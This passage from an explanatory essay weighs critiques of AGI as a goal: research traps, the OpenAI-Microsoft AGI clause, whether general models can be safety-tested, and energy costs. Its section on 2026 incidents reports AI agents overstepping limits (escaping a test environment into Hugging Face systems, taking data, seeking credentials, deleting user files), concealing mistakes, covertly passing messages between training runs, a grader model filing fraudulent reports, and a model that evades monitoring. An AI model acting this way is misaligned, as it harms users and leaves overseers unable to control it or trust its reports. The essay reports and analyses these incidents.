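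| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that lacks merit | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because the scores bring money and reputation |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | "Holistic" benchmarks bundle unrelated tasks that may not match what users need |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and outside experts have no say in the goals | Image recognition mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years later |

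Several of these traps would remain if the field gave up the AGI goal. Researchers chased benchmark scores in image recognition, a narrow task, long before most of them talked about AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI aggravates the traps. They support this with examples and citations but do not compare research that pursues AGI with research that does not, so readers have to judge how much worse AGI makes the traps.

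The illusion of consensus is the easiest of these problems to confirm. GPT-6 Astra meets one definition of AGI and probably fails another, so an announcement that AGI has arrived means little unless the company says which definition it is using. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubted that ARC Prize's tests would avoid score-chasing. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points because of the software around the model, which suggests they had a point about headline numbers.

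Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' charge that AGI is a lottery winner has held up less well. The charge applies to goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit, and general-purpose models have since proved major theorems. They could answer that nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if funders had spread it over many goals. They also have a historical case for spreading it. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, but neural networks turned out to be the better approach.

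The paper ends with three recommendations:

1. Researchers should state highly specific goals, so that outsiders can tell whether a system has met them.
2. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, and could divide computing power more evenly among them.
3. The people choosing the goals should include users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and others whom the results affect.

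Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a crisis such as climate change may require a unifying goal, but they don't think a research field should start from the assumption that it needs one.

### Would a better definition be enough?

Someone could accept all six traps and conclude that the field should define AGI properly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this view seriously, and their main example is *Levels of AGI* (2023), Google DeepMind's paper on breadth and ability. It reviews nine earlier definitions, beginning with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit the paper with untangling disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also think a public standard, like the one that grades self-driving cars, could make the values behind a definition explicit. They admit they cannot rule out that such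 work will fix the problems while keeping AGI as the goal.

Critics prefer to drop AGI as a goal partly because people usually want it as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This is a good objection to making AGI the goal of a whole field, but it is weaker against one company that adopts a precise definition while other laboratories work on other things.

They also argue that no definition can remove the term's associations. "Intelligence" and "generality" suggest a benefit for every need, and interested parties can use that suggestion to ask for power and money. Aguilera Briones would have public institutions contest, certify and revise definitions of this kind instead of importing them. That might stop a company from changing its definition when convenient, for instance to one based on profit, but it would not make the term less appealing.

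If the field insists on an overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is the weakest part of the rebuttal, because the phrase is at least as vague as AGI and OpenAI already says that its AGI will benefit all of humanity. They point out that well-established methods exist for checking whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients or consumers. But those methods work on particular products, so they support having specific goals rather than adopting this general one.

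### Rejecting the word and keeping the ambition

Four researchers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reject generality on technical grounds in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They start by denying that people are general. Magnus Carlsen is the best chess player in history by human standards, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily. The researchers argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive the tasks they cannot do.

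Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that a real brain can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems.

Their case for specialization relies on the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning or search method does better than any other, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. They also argue that if a system divides a fixed budget *E* equally among *n* tasks, each task gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what focusing on one task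 can achieve, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it.

The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything computable, but few AI companies need one. The theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about have much in common. A model that learns French for translation can use it again to summarize a French contract, so the tasks do not simply divide the budget between them. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that related tasks can help one another, though unrelated ones can interfere. They also acknowledge that a broad system might match the specialists if it sent each request to a specialized part of itself. Such a system would still be general from the point of view of a user or a regulator.

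They are also skeptical of models that produce text one token at a time, and repeat LeCun's argument that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance *e* of being a fatal mistake, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.01, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. The argument has failed as a forecast, because models now check and revise their work over long tasks.

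Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has been proposed as a replacement for AGI. It means AI that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot do. It would be measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. This resembles ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but requires exceeding people rather than matching them. It is also more demanding than the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues. A laboratory aiming for AGI could adopt the new term and pursue a more ambitious version of its current goal.

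The proposal also leaves open which tasks count as useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria, but call the choice largely separate from their argument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider that choice the main thing researchers should discuss.

How far the proposal would satisfy Gebru and Torres depends on which system a company releases. A system specialized in protein folding has a defined task, and testers can compare its predictions with structures that biologists have measured. The learning system behind it is valued for picking up new tasks quickly, so if the company sold access to that system, testers would again have no defined task to check it against.

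## What the promise of AGI does for companies

Gebru and Torres explain the AGI goal by the beliefs of the people who set it. Other critics start from what a company gains by announcing it. They think a company can profit from the promise of AGI for years without delivering it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues this in a chapter on "AGI mythology". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender do so in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), and James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, does so in his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025).

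### Five ways the promise helps

The promise of AGI helps companies raise money, which they need because training large models costs a great deal before anyone buys anything. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus. Instead, it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz. O'Sullivan argues that normal business measures start to look irrelevant once investors believe a company is building humanity's last invention.

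The large AI companies now have substantial sales, but their planned spending is far greater. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a November 2 securities filing covered by Fortune. The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

A grand mission also attracts staff and keeps them together. Hanna and Bender write that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors, argues that the people who end up building AGI mostly believed in it already, because few students train for a career they consider impossible or undesirable.

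Companies can use the same promise to ask for public support. In January 2025 the investor Masayoshi Son stood beside President Trump at the announcement of Stargate, a plan to build enormous data centers, and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and would open a golden age. Hanna and Bender use Stargate to illustrate how AGI's promise influences governments, and they worry most about public spending. But Stargate is a private venture, so it is better evidence of political backing than of demands for public money.

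Companies can resist regulation more easily when policymakers think their country is in a race to build AGI. O'Sullivan describes the reasoning that caution is reckless because slowing down lets a less careful rival get there first. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate then removed. Officials did not always have a clear idea of what they were racing to build. Salvaggio traces how the definition of AGI changed during a single interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. It began as doing anything a person can do at a computer, "but better", and ended as replacing people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that a calculator would meet the second definition.

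Finally, a large enough future benefit can make any present harm look small. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed worries about the climate harm from data centers, arguing that people are not organized to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance. AI Now objects that people who sold earlier technical fixes had to show how those fixes would work. Schmidt's argument doesn't explain how AGI would solve climate change. It would justify almost any amount of electricity use, because nobody can calculate the savings from an undescribed invention.

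### The AGI clause

The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft are the best evidence of how money affects the meaning of AGI, because for seven years large sums depended on what the term meant.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by comparing machines with people at "most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI uses nearly the same words, as techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft's commercial rights covered technology short of AGI and would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI.

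That gave OpenAI a way out of the partnership. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI would declare it too early. Microsoft could not easily protect itself by building its own AGI, because the deal barred it from trying and capped the size of the models it could train (Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*).

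A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison quotes this from The Information, a technology news site that described documents OpenAI had given to investors.

This test has little to do with intelligence. A narrow system for placing advertisements could pass it by earning enough, while a system that did most human work without making a profit would fail. The test makes sense as protection for an investor, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay what Microsoft was owed. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times the amount invested. According to California Insider, the target was to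 rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in a little under four years. If the AGI threshold rose with what investors were owed, it would have gone up every year even with no change in AI.

The companies revised the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026. OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) give the following terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it, then an independent expert panel verifies it | No announced term depends on it |
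| Microsoft's license to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and continues through 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |

After the 2025 revision, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own, but a verified declaration would still have ended the payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. The 2026 revision made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. GeekWire relays a report that the payments are capped at $38 billion.

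A little over four months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman connected the new era with AI that uses a computer as a person does. That standard differs from the charter's, and AGI Society found that his statement gave no definition or test.

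The timing does not prove that the announcement was delayed for financial reasons. Astra is much more capable than its predecessors, and Brockman may simply have been impressed. But the incentives had changed. A year earlier, the same statement from an OpenAI president might have started a dispute over billions of dollars. By September 2026 it had no contractual consequences, and it may have appealed to investors, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the launch came ahead of a planned stock market listing.

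### How well the criticism has lasted

Several of the critics' claims about what AI could do are also now out of date. In 2025 Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words. AI Now cited scholars who held that large models can only reflect or remix what people have already made. It also dismissed FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, as a measure of a very narrow ability to answer closed questions. General-purpose models have since proved major theorems, which is hard to describe as remixing. O'Sullivan's observation that human-level AI has always been a couple of decades away is also less persuasive now that serious people disagree about whether it has already arrived.

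AI Now and Salvaggio both cite a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That figure is weak evidence about 2026. Salvaggio also reports that 77% would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This second result dates less quickly because better models do not refute a preference about priorities, although the researchers might answer differently today.

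The claim that AGI talk distracts governments from present harms is harder to assess. O'Sullivan contrasts the attention paid to extinction with the treatment of warehouse workers who must move as software dictates and content moderators traumatized by the material they screen. His evidence is that governments put their strongest obligations on large future models. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump had revoked it almost a year before the essay appeared, which makes it weaker evidence of current government priorities. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, but acknowledges that it regulates present harms too. To support the claim, he would need a case in which lawmakers dropped a rule about, say, workplace surveillance because they were busy with superintelligence. The essay doesn't give one, though it may well have happened.

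The claim about investment has better support. O'Sullivan argues that forecasts of AGI are partly self-fulfilling because they draw money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. Lesan, the Ethiopian translation startup, lost investors this way.

AI Now's point about expertise also holds however capable models become. Forecasts of AGI tend to treat engineers as the experts on a great change, and nurses or teachers as people it will happen to. But a nurse knows which parts of a shift a machine could safely take over.

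### Sincere belief and useful rhetoric

Defenders of the companies can reply that the founders believed in AGI before there was any money in it. OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit or damage society. In emails from that year, which were shown at the Musk trial and described by techyes, Sam Altman planned the laboratory with Musk and mentioned a letter that apparently would have called for AI regulation. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI in its early days. This is good evidence that the founders believed in AGI, but weaker evidence about the thousands of employees and investors who arrived later, when the money was obvious. Even in those first emails, Altman asked Musk to support the laboratory publicly because it would help with recruiting.

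A second reply is that the promises have largely come true. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

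Anthropic's filing supports this, with some qualifications. Its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. O'Sullivan had written that such companies had yet to show a consistent path to supporting themselves, but Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter. In the third, it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. So the company is now selling more than a promise, but its $895 billion of commitments make sense only if growth continues for years. The revenue also doesn't show whether the products are AGI, because customers pay for useful software whether or not it is called that.

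The third reply is that companies trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to publish warnings that invite regulation. Critics answer that warnings make a company look both powerful and responsible. O'Sullivan calls the executives who issue them "entrepreneurs of the apocalypse", and AI Now thinks that talk of existential risk has sped up the industry. But if reassurance and alarm are both marketing, nothing a company publishes could count against the critics' theory.

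Actions that cost a company money are more informative than statements: a delay loses sales, whereas a general warning about extinction costs little. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after finding that its hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. It still released the model, so a skeptic can fairly ask what finding would have led OpenAI to withhold it.

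People often use OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a test of this kind. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candor, many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that it was about profit all along. Microsoft's motive was surely commercial, but the employees may have thought Altman was the best person to carry out the mission, or worried about their shares, or both.

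Private documents are better evidence of what a company believes than public statements, because they were not written for the public. The 2019 contract shows that OpenAI used the charter's definition of AGI in private and bargained for the right to keep what would be its most valuable invention from its largest investor. It would have had little reason to do that if it thought of AGI only as a slogan. Once the sums grew large, that definition reportedly gave way to a profit test. The record as a whole suggests that people at OpenAI believed in AGI and also found the belief very useful.

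Whether they were sincere affects how much weight a legislator should give to a company's forecast, and whether to trust a promise to stop if a model proves dangerous. It matters much less to whether AGI is a good goal, because the sincerity of the people who build or sell a system doesn't determine whether it works well or whether anyone knows how to test it.

Whether AGI is mainly a sales term or a goal that company leaders believe in affects which remedy would work. If it were mainly a sales term, regulators could do a good deal by requiring any company that uses it with investors to name its test for AGI and report the score. But if the leaders believe in AGI, asking them to give up the word will not change what they build. OpenAI and Microsoft in effect tried this when they took AGI out of their contract in April 2026, and OpenAI still released its most capable general-purpose model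 that September.

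## The argument that a general system cannot be tested for safety

The argument about testing concerns the systems themselves and does not depend on what the companies believe or earn. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru contrasts speech recognition with ChatGPT. In speech recognition, the input is constrained, the output is defined, and engineers know how the two should relate, whereas ChatGPT takes any input and can produce any output. She says such a system is "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task". In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres call these systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" and add that nobody can design appropriate tests to determine what people should and shouldn't use them for.

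The argument is that a safety test requires a stated task, a description of the operating conditions, and a criterion for failure. For the Icelandic recognizer, the task might be to transcribe calls to a clinic, the conditions might be adult callers on ordinary phones, and a failure might be any transcribed sentence that the caller didn't say. A company that sells a model for any task has stated none of these, so no test can show that the model is safe. Even the criterion for failure depends on the task, because inventing a sentence is a serious fault in a transcript but a normal part of writing a short story.

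This argument combines two objections. The first is that a general system would need too many trials, and the second, an objection in principle, is that nobody can say which trials to run. The arithmetic helps to separate them.

### How many trials a safety claim takes

A system that passes *n* independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate *p* above zero, because the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. To bound the failure rate at 0.1%, testers therefore need about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 in total if one of them fails.

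Now suppose the recognizer has to work for five accents, at four levels of background noise, on three kinds of microphone. That makes 60 conditions and 180,000 trials, or 500 hours of audio if each clip lasts ten seconds. This is a lot for a small language, but feasible. The standard isn't especially strict, since a service that transcribes a million clips a day could meet it and still fail 1,000 times a day.

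Testing a general system on 10,000 tasks, under 60 conditions each, would take 1.8 billion trials. If a person took a minute to check each trial, about 15,000 people would need a year to check them all.

The 1.8 billion figure is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that testers need a separate bound for every combination of task and condition. A tester who wants only the average failure rate needs just 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use, however many tasks they cover. Computers can also run trials and grade many of them.

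For serious failures, there is good reason to demand more than a low average failure rate. Suppose a model fails on one request in twenty from a group that makes up 1% of its users, and never fails for anyone else. Its average failure rate is 0.05%, which is well within the target, but the model is unsafe for that group.

The objection in principle is harder to answer because nobody can list the tasks, and the figure of 10,000 is made up. Users keep finding new things to ask for, and developers keep connecting models to new software. Testers have no real use to sample from before release, and any sample they take later goes out of date. They can report that a model rarely failed on requests like the ones they tried. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "external validity" for whether such a result carries over to other requests, and they argue that vague goals undermine it.

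Narrow systems have this problem too, as Smith's example of the radar and the moon showed. Defining the task shortens the list of conditions but does not guarantee that the list is complete.

### The Whisper study

Gebru's main example is Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. Earlier recognizers made mistakes, she says, but they didn't produce long stretches of made-up text. She recalls a remark about a necklace that Whisper turned into a story about a man with a "terror knife" who killed people. In the study behind the example, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the speaker was instead describing a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed that correctly, then added several made-up sentences that included the knife and the killings.

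The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut them into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from run to run, so they looked for passages that differed and checked those by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

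Of the transcriptions with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful. The harmful text included descriptions of violence, made-up names or illnesses, and imitations of a video presenter thanking viewers or giving out a web address. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. People with aphasia pause for longer, and inventions were more common where pauses were longer. Healthcare Brew (2024) pointed out that such errors could put false information into patients' assessment records. Gebru adds that nobody can check a transcript against what the patient said if the recording has not been kept.

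OpenAI improved the service quickly, and in December 2023 only 12 of the 187 segments still produced inventions. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, which biased the comparison in favor of the other services. Even if the segments had been a random sample, finding no inventions in 187 trials would only put an upper bound of 1.6% on another service's failure rate, which is higher than Whisper's own 1.4%.

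Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three recent speech recognizers from other developers on recordings of noise, and they produced text for 25% to 29% of the files.

Whisper itself still does this. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that the large-v3 version wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, compared with 85.7% for large-v2. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for large-v3 on a larger set of recordings without speech, and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier measurement of 40.3%. These figures can't be compared with the original 1.4%,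 because every clip in the 2023 study contained some speech. On the original recordings, a modified version called *CrisperWhisper* (2024) produced no harmful inventions, but it got stuck repeating text on ten of them.

In Zolkepli's tests, carefully read speech produced failures in 0.01% of clips, while YouTube audio with heavy background noise produced them in 54.7%. Anyone who tested only on read speech would conclude that the problem barely existed. The usual score, word error rate, would not have helped, because it is undefined for silence, where the correct transcript has no words.

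The definition of failure matters as much as the choice of recordings. A tester who counted only invented words would give the best score to a recognizer that never wrote anything. One Malay version of Whisper, which its developers had trained to write nothing for noise, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also deleted the speech from 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated.

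Whisper therefore only partly supports Gebru's argument. She calls it one giant model that does many things, and it does cover 99 languages and translate between some of them. But it takes in audio and returns text, which is the constrained input and defined output she asks for, and it still failed in a way that its standard score could not detect. The defined task did help once researchers knew what to look for. They could measure the fault with a few dozen silent clips and compare repairs, whereas checking whether ChatGPT has invented something in a legal memo can take a lawyer an afternoon.

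### Processors, operating systems and doctors

People rely on other general-purpose technologies without testing them for every use. Hospitals and banks depend on processors, which can run any program. Processor makers can offer assurance because they specify what each instruction must do, test the instructions separately, and prove some properties mathematically. An operating system likewise offers programs a specified set of services. Makers of processors and operating systems do not promise that every program will be safe.

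This defeats the simplest version of the argument, that breadth of use alone makes assurance impossible, but it applies less well to language models. Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that they are opaque because their internal principles of operation are unknown. Researchers have since learned something about those principles, but testers still have no list of basic operations that they could check one by one and then trust in combination. *Testing Software Systems* (2022) includes the engineers' maxim that "quality must be designed into a product, not tested". Developers of large models design the training, but they discover much of the resulting behavior afterward, by testing.

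Doctors are a closer comparison, since nobody can fully specify what a doctor should do either. A medical exam tests only a small sample of medicine. Examiners accept this because people who know the sampled topics usually know related ones, and usually notice when they don't know enough. The same inference is risky for a model like GPT-5, whose abilities are more uneven than those of nearly all medical candidates.

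The other safeguards for doctors transfer better to AI. New doctors work under supervision, licenses limit what they may do, and patients can sue. A hospital could supervise a model in much the same way, and a court could hold its maker liable. But a flaw in a popular model reaches all of its customers at once, many more people than one doctor's bad habit would affect.

### Testing for dangers instead of uses

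Developers of general models test for particular dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, rather than trying to test every use. A list of catastrophes is much shorter than a list of tasks, and it gives testers a definition of failure, which a general product otherwise lacks.

These tests work best on weak models. If experts try hard to get useful help with a weapon and fail, the model is probably safe in that respect, whatever people use it for. This reasoning no longer applies once a model can provide such help. After OpenAI found that Astra's hacking skills might be "critical", it had to show either that safeguards would hold or that the model would behave safely. Both claims again depend on the conditions in which the model is used.

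The list of dangers to test for can also be incomplete. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that used an internal store of software as a message board, passing requests and answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. Probably few testers had thought to check for this.

### Safety cases, staged release and monitoring

A more ambitious reply is to write a safety case, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a general model, it would cover only part of what the model can do. For example, engineers might argue only that hospital staff can safely use the model to draft discharge letters if a doctor reads each one.

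Safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf makes a similar proposal in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (2023), adapting the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the roads, weather and speeds a vehicle is meant to handle. Trail of Bits, the security company that published the paper, told a US government agency that auditors should check verifiable claims and treat benchmark scores only as evidence for those claims. Jeffrey Snover goes further in a blog post that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarizes, arguing that AI is a component and that safety is a property of the system people build around it.

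These proposals incorporate much of Gebru and Torres's argument. They make a general model testable by specifying the task, conditions and criterion that its makers left out. But they depart from the conclusion that the model itself has to be narrow.

Staged release and monitoring can reveal faults in uses that testers did not anticipate. A company can give a model to a small group first, watch what happens, and withdraw it if necessary. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT caused it. But this approach finds many failures only after they have harmed someone, so it suits errors that can be reversed and is a poor way to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

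### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's own disclosures are the best recent evidence of how these replies work in practice. By mid-October 2026, the company had published 19 cases in which its agents acted without authorization or against instructions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Models took data they had no permission to take, sought credentials, and concealed mistakes. In the most serious case, models under evaluation got out of their test environment and gained access to some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity by September 26.

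The incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the number of runs. They are better evidence of how well misbehavior is detected. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, the model's written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, and the automated grader still marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another, from October, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. So although computers could in principle grade 1.8 billion trials, somebody would first have to establish how often the graders are wrong. Yoshua Bengio thinks a bad grader can also encourage misbehavior, because training makes cheating more likely if a model that cheated gets a high score.

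METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an organization that evaluates AI models, is more encouraging about monitoring. It includes 25 incidents in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and hid something. The agent did not effectively disable monitors or erase the record in any of the listed incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all "if applied". OpenAI says it has now extended monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company rated the misses as low-severity. The replay is a reasonable check on a repair, but it tests the monitor on failures the company already knew about.

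System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have a different weakness. A developer can report accurate test results in a card without specifying any result that would have stopped the release, and then no result counts as a failure in the sense that matters for safety. OpenAI says it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before the Hugging Face breach, and had mentioned them in places including its safety page for GPT-5.6 (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Testing had therefore picked up part of the problem, but the company admits that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behavior. It also released Astra despite its own warning that the model was harder to monitor.

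Released models also cause damage. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, describes a model that deleted customers' files and entire databases without their consent. Testers could have checked for that failure, since deleting data without permission is a fault in almost any task.

### Using a model and building one

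The testing argument shows that nobody should rely on a general model for a serious job unless someone has tested it for that job, in the conditions where it will be used, against a stated criterion of failure. Strong results elsewhere don't excuse a developer from this testing. A hospital that wants a failure rate below 0.1% for patient notes needs 3,000 trials without a failure in each condition, whether it buys a narrow speech recognizer or a general model. It may have to repeat them after every update, given how much Whisper changed between May and December 2023.

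Gebru and Torres draw the stronger conclusion that developers shouldn't build such models at all. This requires a further premise, that once a general model exists, people will use it in untested ways and nobody can prevent it. The premise is close to true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't withdraw them or monitor how they are used. It is less true of a model that a company runs on its own computers. The company could restrict the model to tested uses, though it would lose much of its appeal as a general-purpose product.

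The incidents also offer some support for the stronger conclusion, because many of them occurred during training or evaluation, before there was any product to restrict. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio wrote in Science that governance should address AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". Gebru doubts that a test can establish safety, while they are concerned that running the test could itself do harm, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

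How far this counts against building general models depends on whether developers can contain them. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have argued that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, attributed the incidents to both inadequate controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. Chen also said that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at full speed. The incidents support strict conditions on training if better isolation works, but they support not building general models if the models keep finding ways out.

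The danger during testing comes mainly from a system's autonomy and skill. An agent built solely to find security holes would count as a narrow system, but it has many more ways to break into another company's computers during a test than a very broad model that can only answer questions.

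## Energy, labor and data costs of building general models

Even a general model that passed every safety test would need electricity, people to label its training material, and large amounts of other people's writing. Gebru and Torres cite these needs as reasons against pursuing AGI, as does Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI. Hao told the AI Now Institute that Silicon Valley takes labor, data and minerals from poorer countries much as empires once did.

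The energy, labor and data costs of general models can have three causes. One is generality, if a system that must do everything needs more of a resource than a system that does one thing. Another is scale, if larger models use more. The third is how a company behaves, for example when it pays workers badly. Costs that come from generality or scale count against AGI itself, at least while AGI requires large models, whereas bad pay is a reason to raise pay rather than to abandon AGI.

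### Energy for the same task

In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell made the first systematic comparison of the energy that narrow and general models use to answer requests. They tested the eight most downloaded narrow models for each of ten tasks, along with eight general models from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families. All the models ran on the same type of chip and answered 1,000 requests from each test set, ten times. Three tasks allowed a direct comparison. The table gives emissions in grams of CO₂ equivalent per 1,000 requests.

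| Comparison | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive (one narrow model, two larger general ones) | 0.32 | 2.66 and 4.67 |
| Answering science questions (most efficient narrow models) | 0.3 | 10 |
| Answering questions (models with a few hundred million parameters) | 0.70 | 2.34 and 2.36 |
| Summarizing a text | 4 to 10 | 20 to 30 |

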